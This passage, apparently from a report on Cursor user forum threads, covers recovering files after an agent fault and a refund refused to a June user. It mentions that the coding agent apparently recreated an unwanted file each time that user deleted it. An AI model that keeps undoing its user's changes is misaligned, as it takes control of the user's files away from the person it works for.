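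These recovery steps assume that the agent has stopped. If it is still running, it can change the restored files again, as it apparently did each time the June user deleted the unwanted file. The thread does not show whether that user tried the checkpoints or either git command. The December user had asked in advance for no more "workarounds", arguing that more damage was certain whatever anyone did and that Cursor should fix the bug.

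Cursor's support team refused to give the June user a refund, saying that once usage begins, its charges cover "real compute costs" from the companies that supply the models. The user replied that the request was for the more than eight unused months, not for computing that Cursor had already paid for.

The user was right on that point, because Cursor had not yet incurred any computing costs for those months. The company could have given a better reason, such as the terms of an annual plan or the lack of a confirmed fault, but neither appears in the message the user quoted. The forum staff member said the support team would follow up on the refund through the user's ticket, though the user said that team had already rejected the request. The thread does not record a refund.
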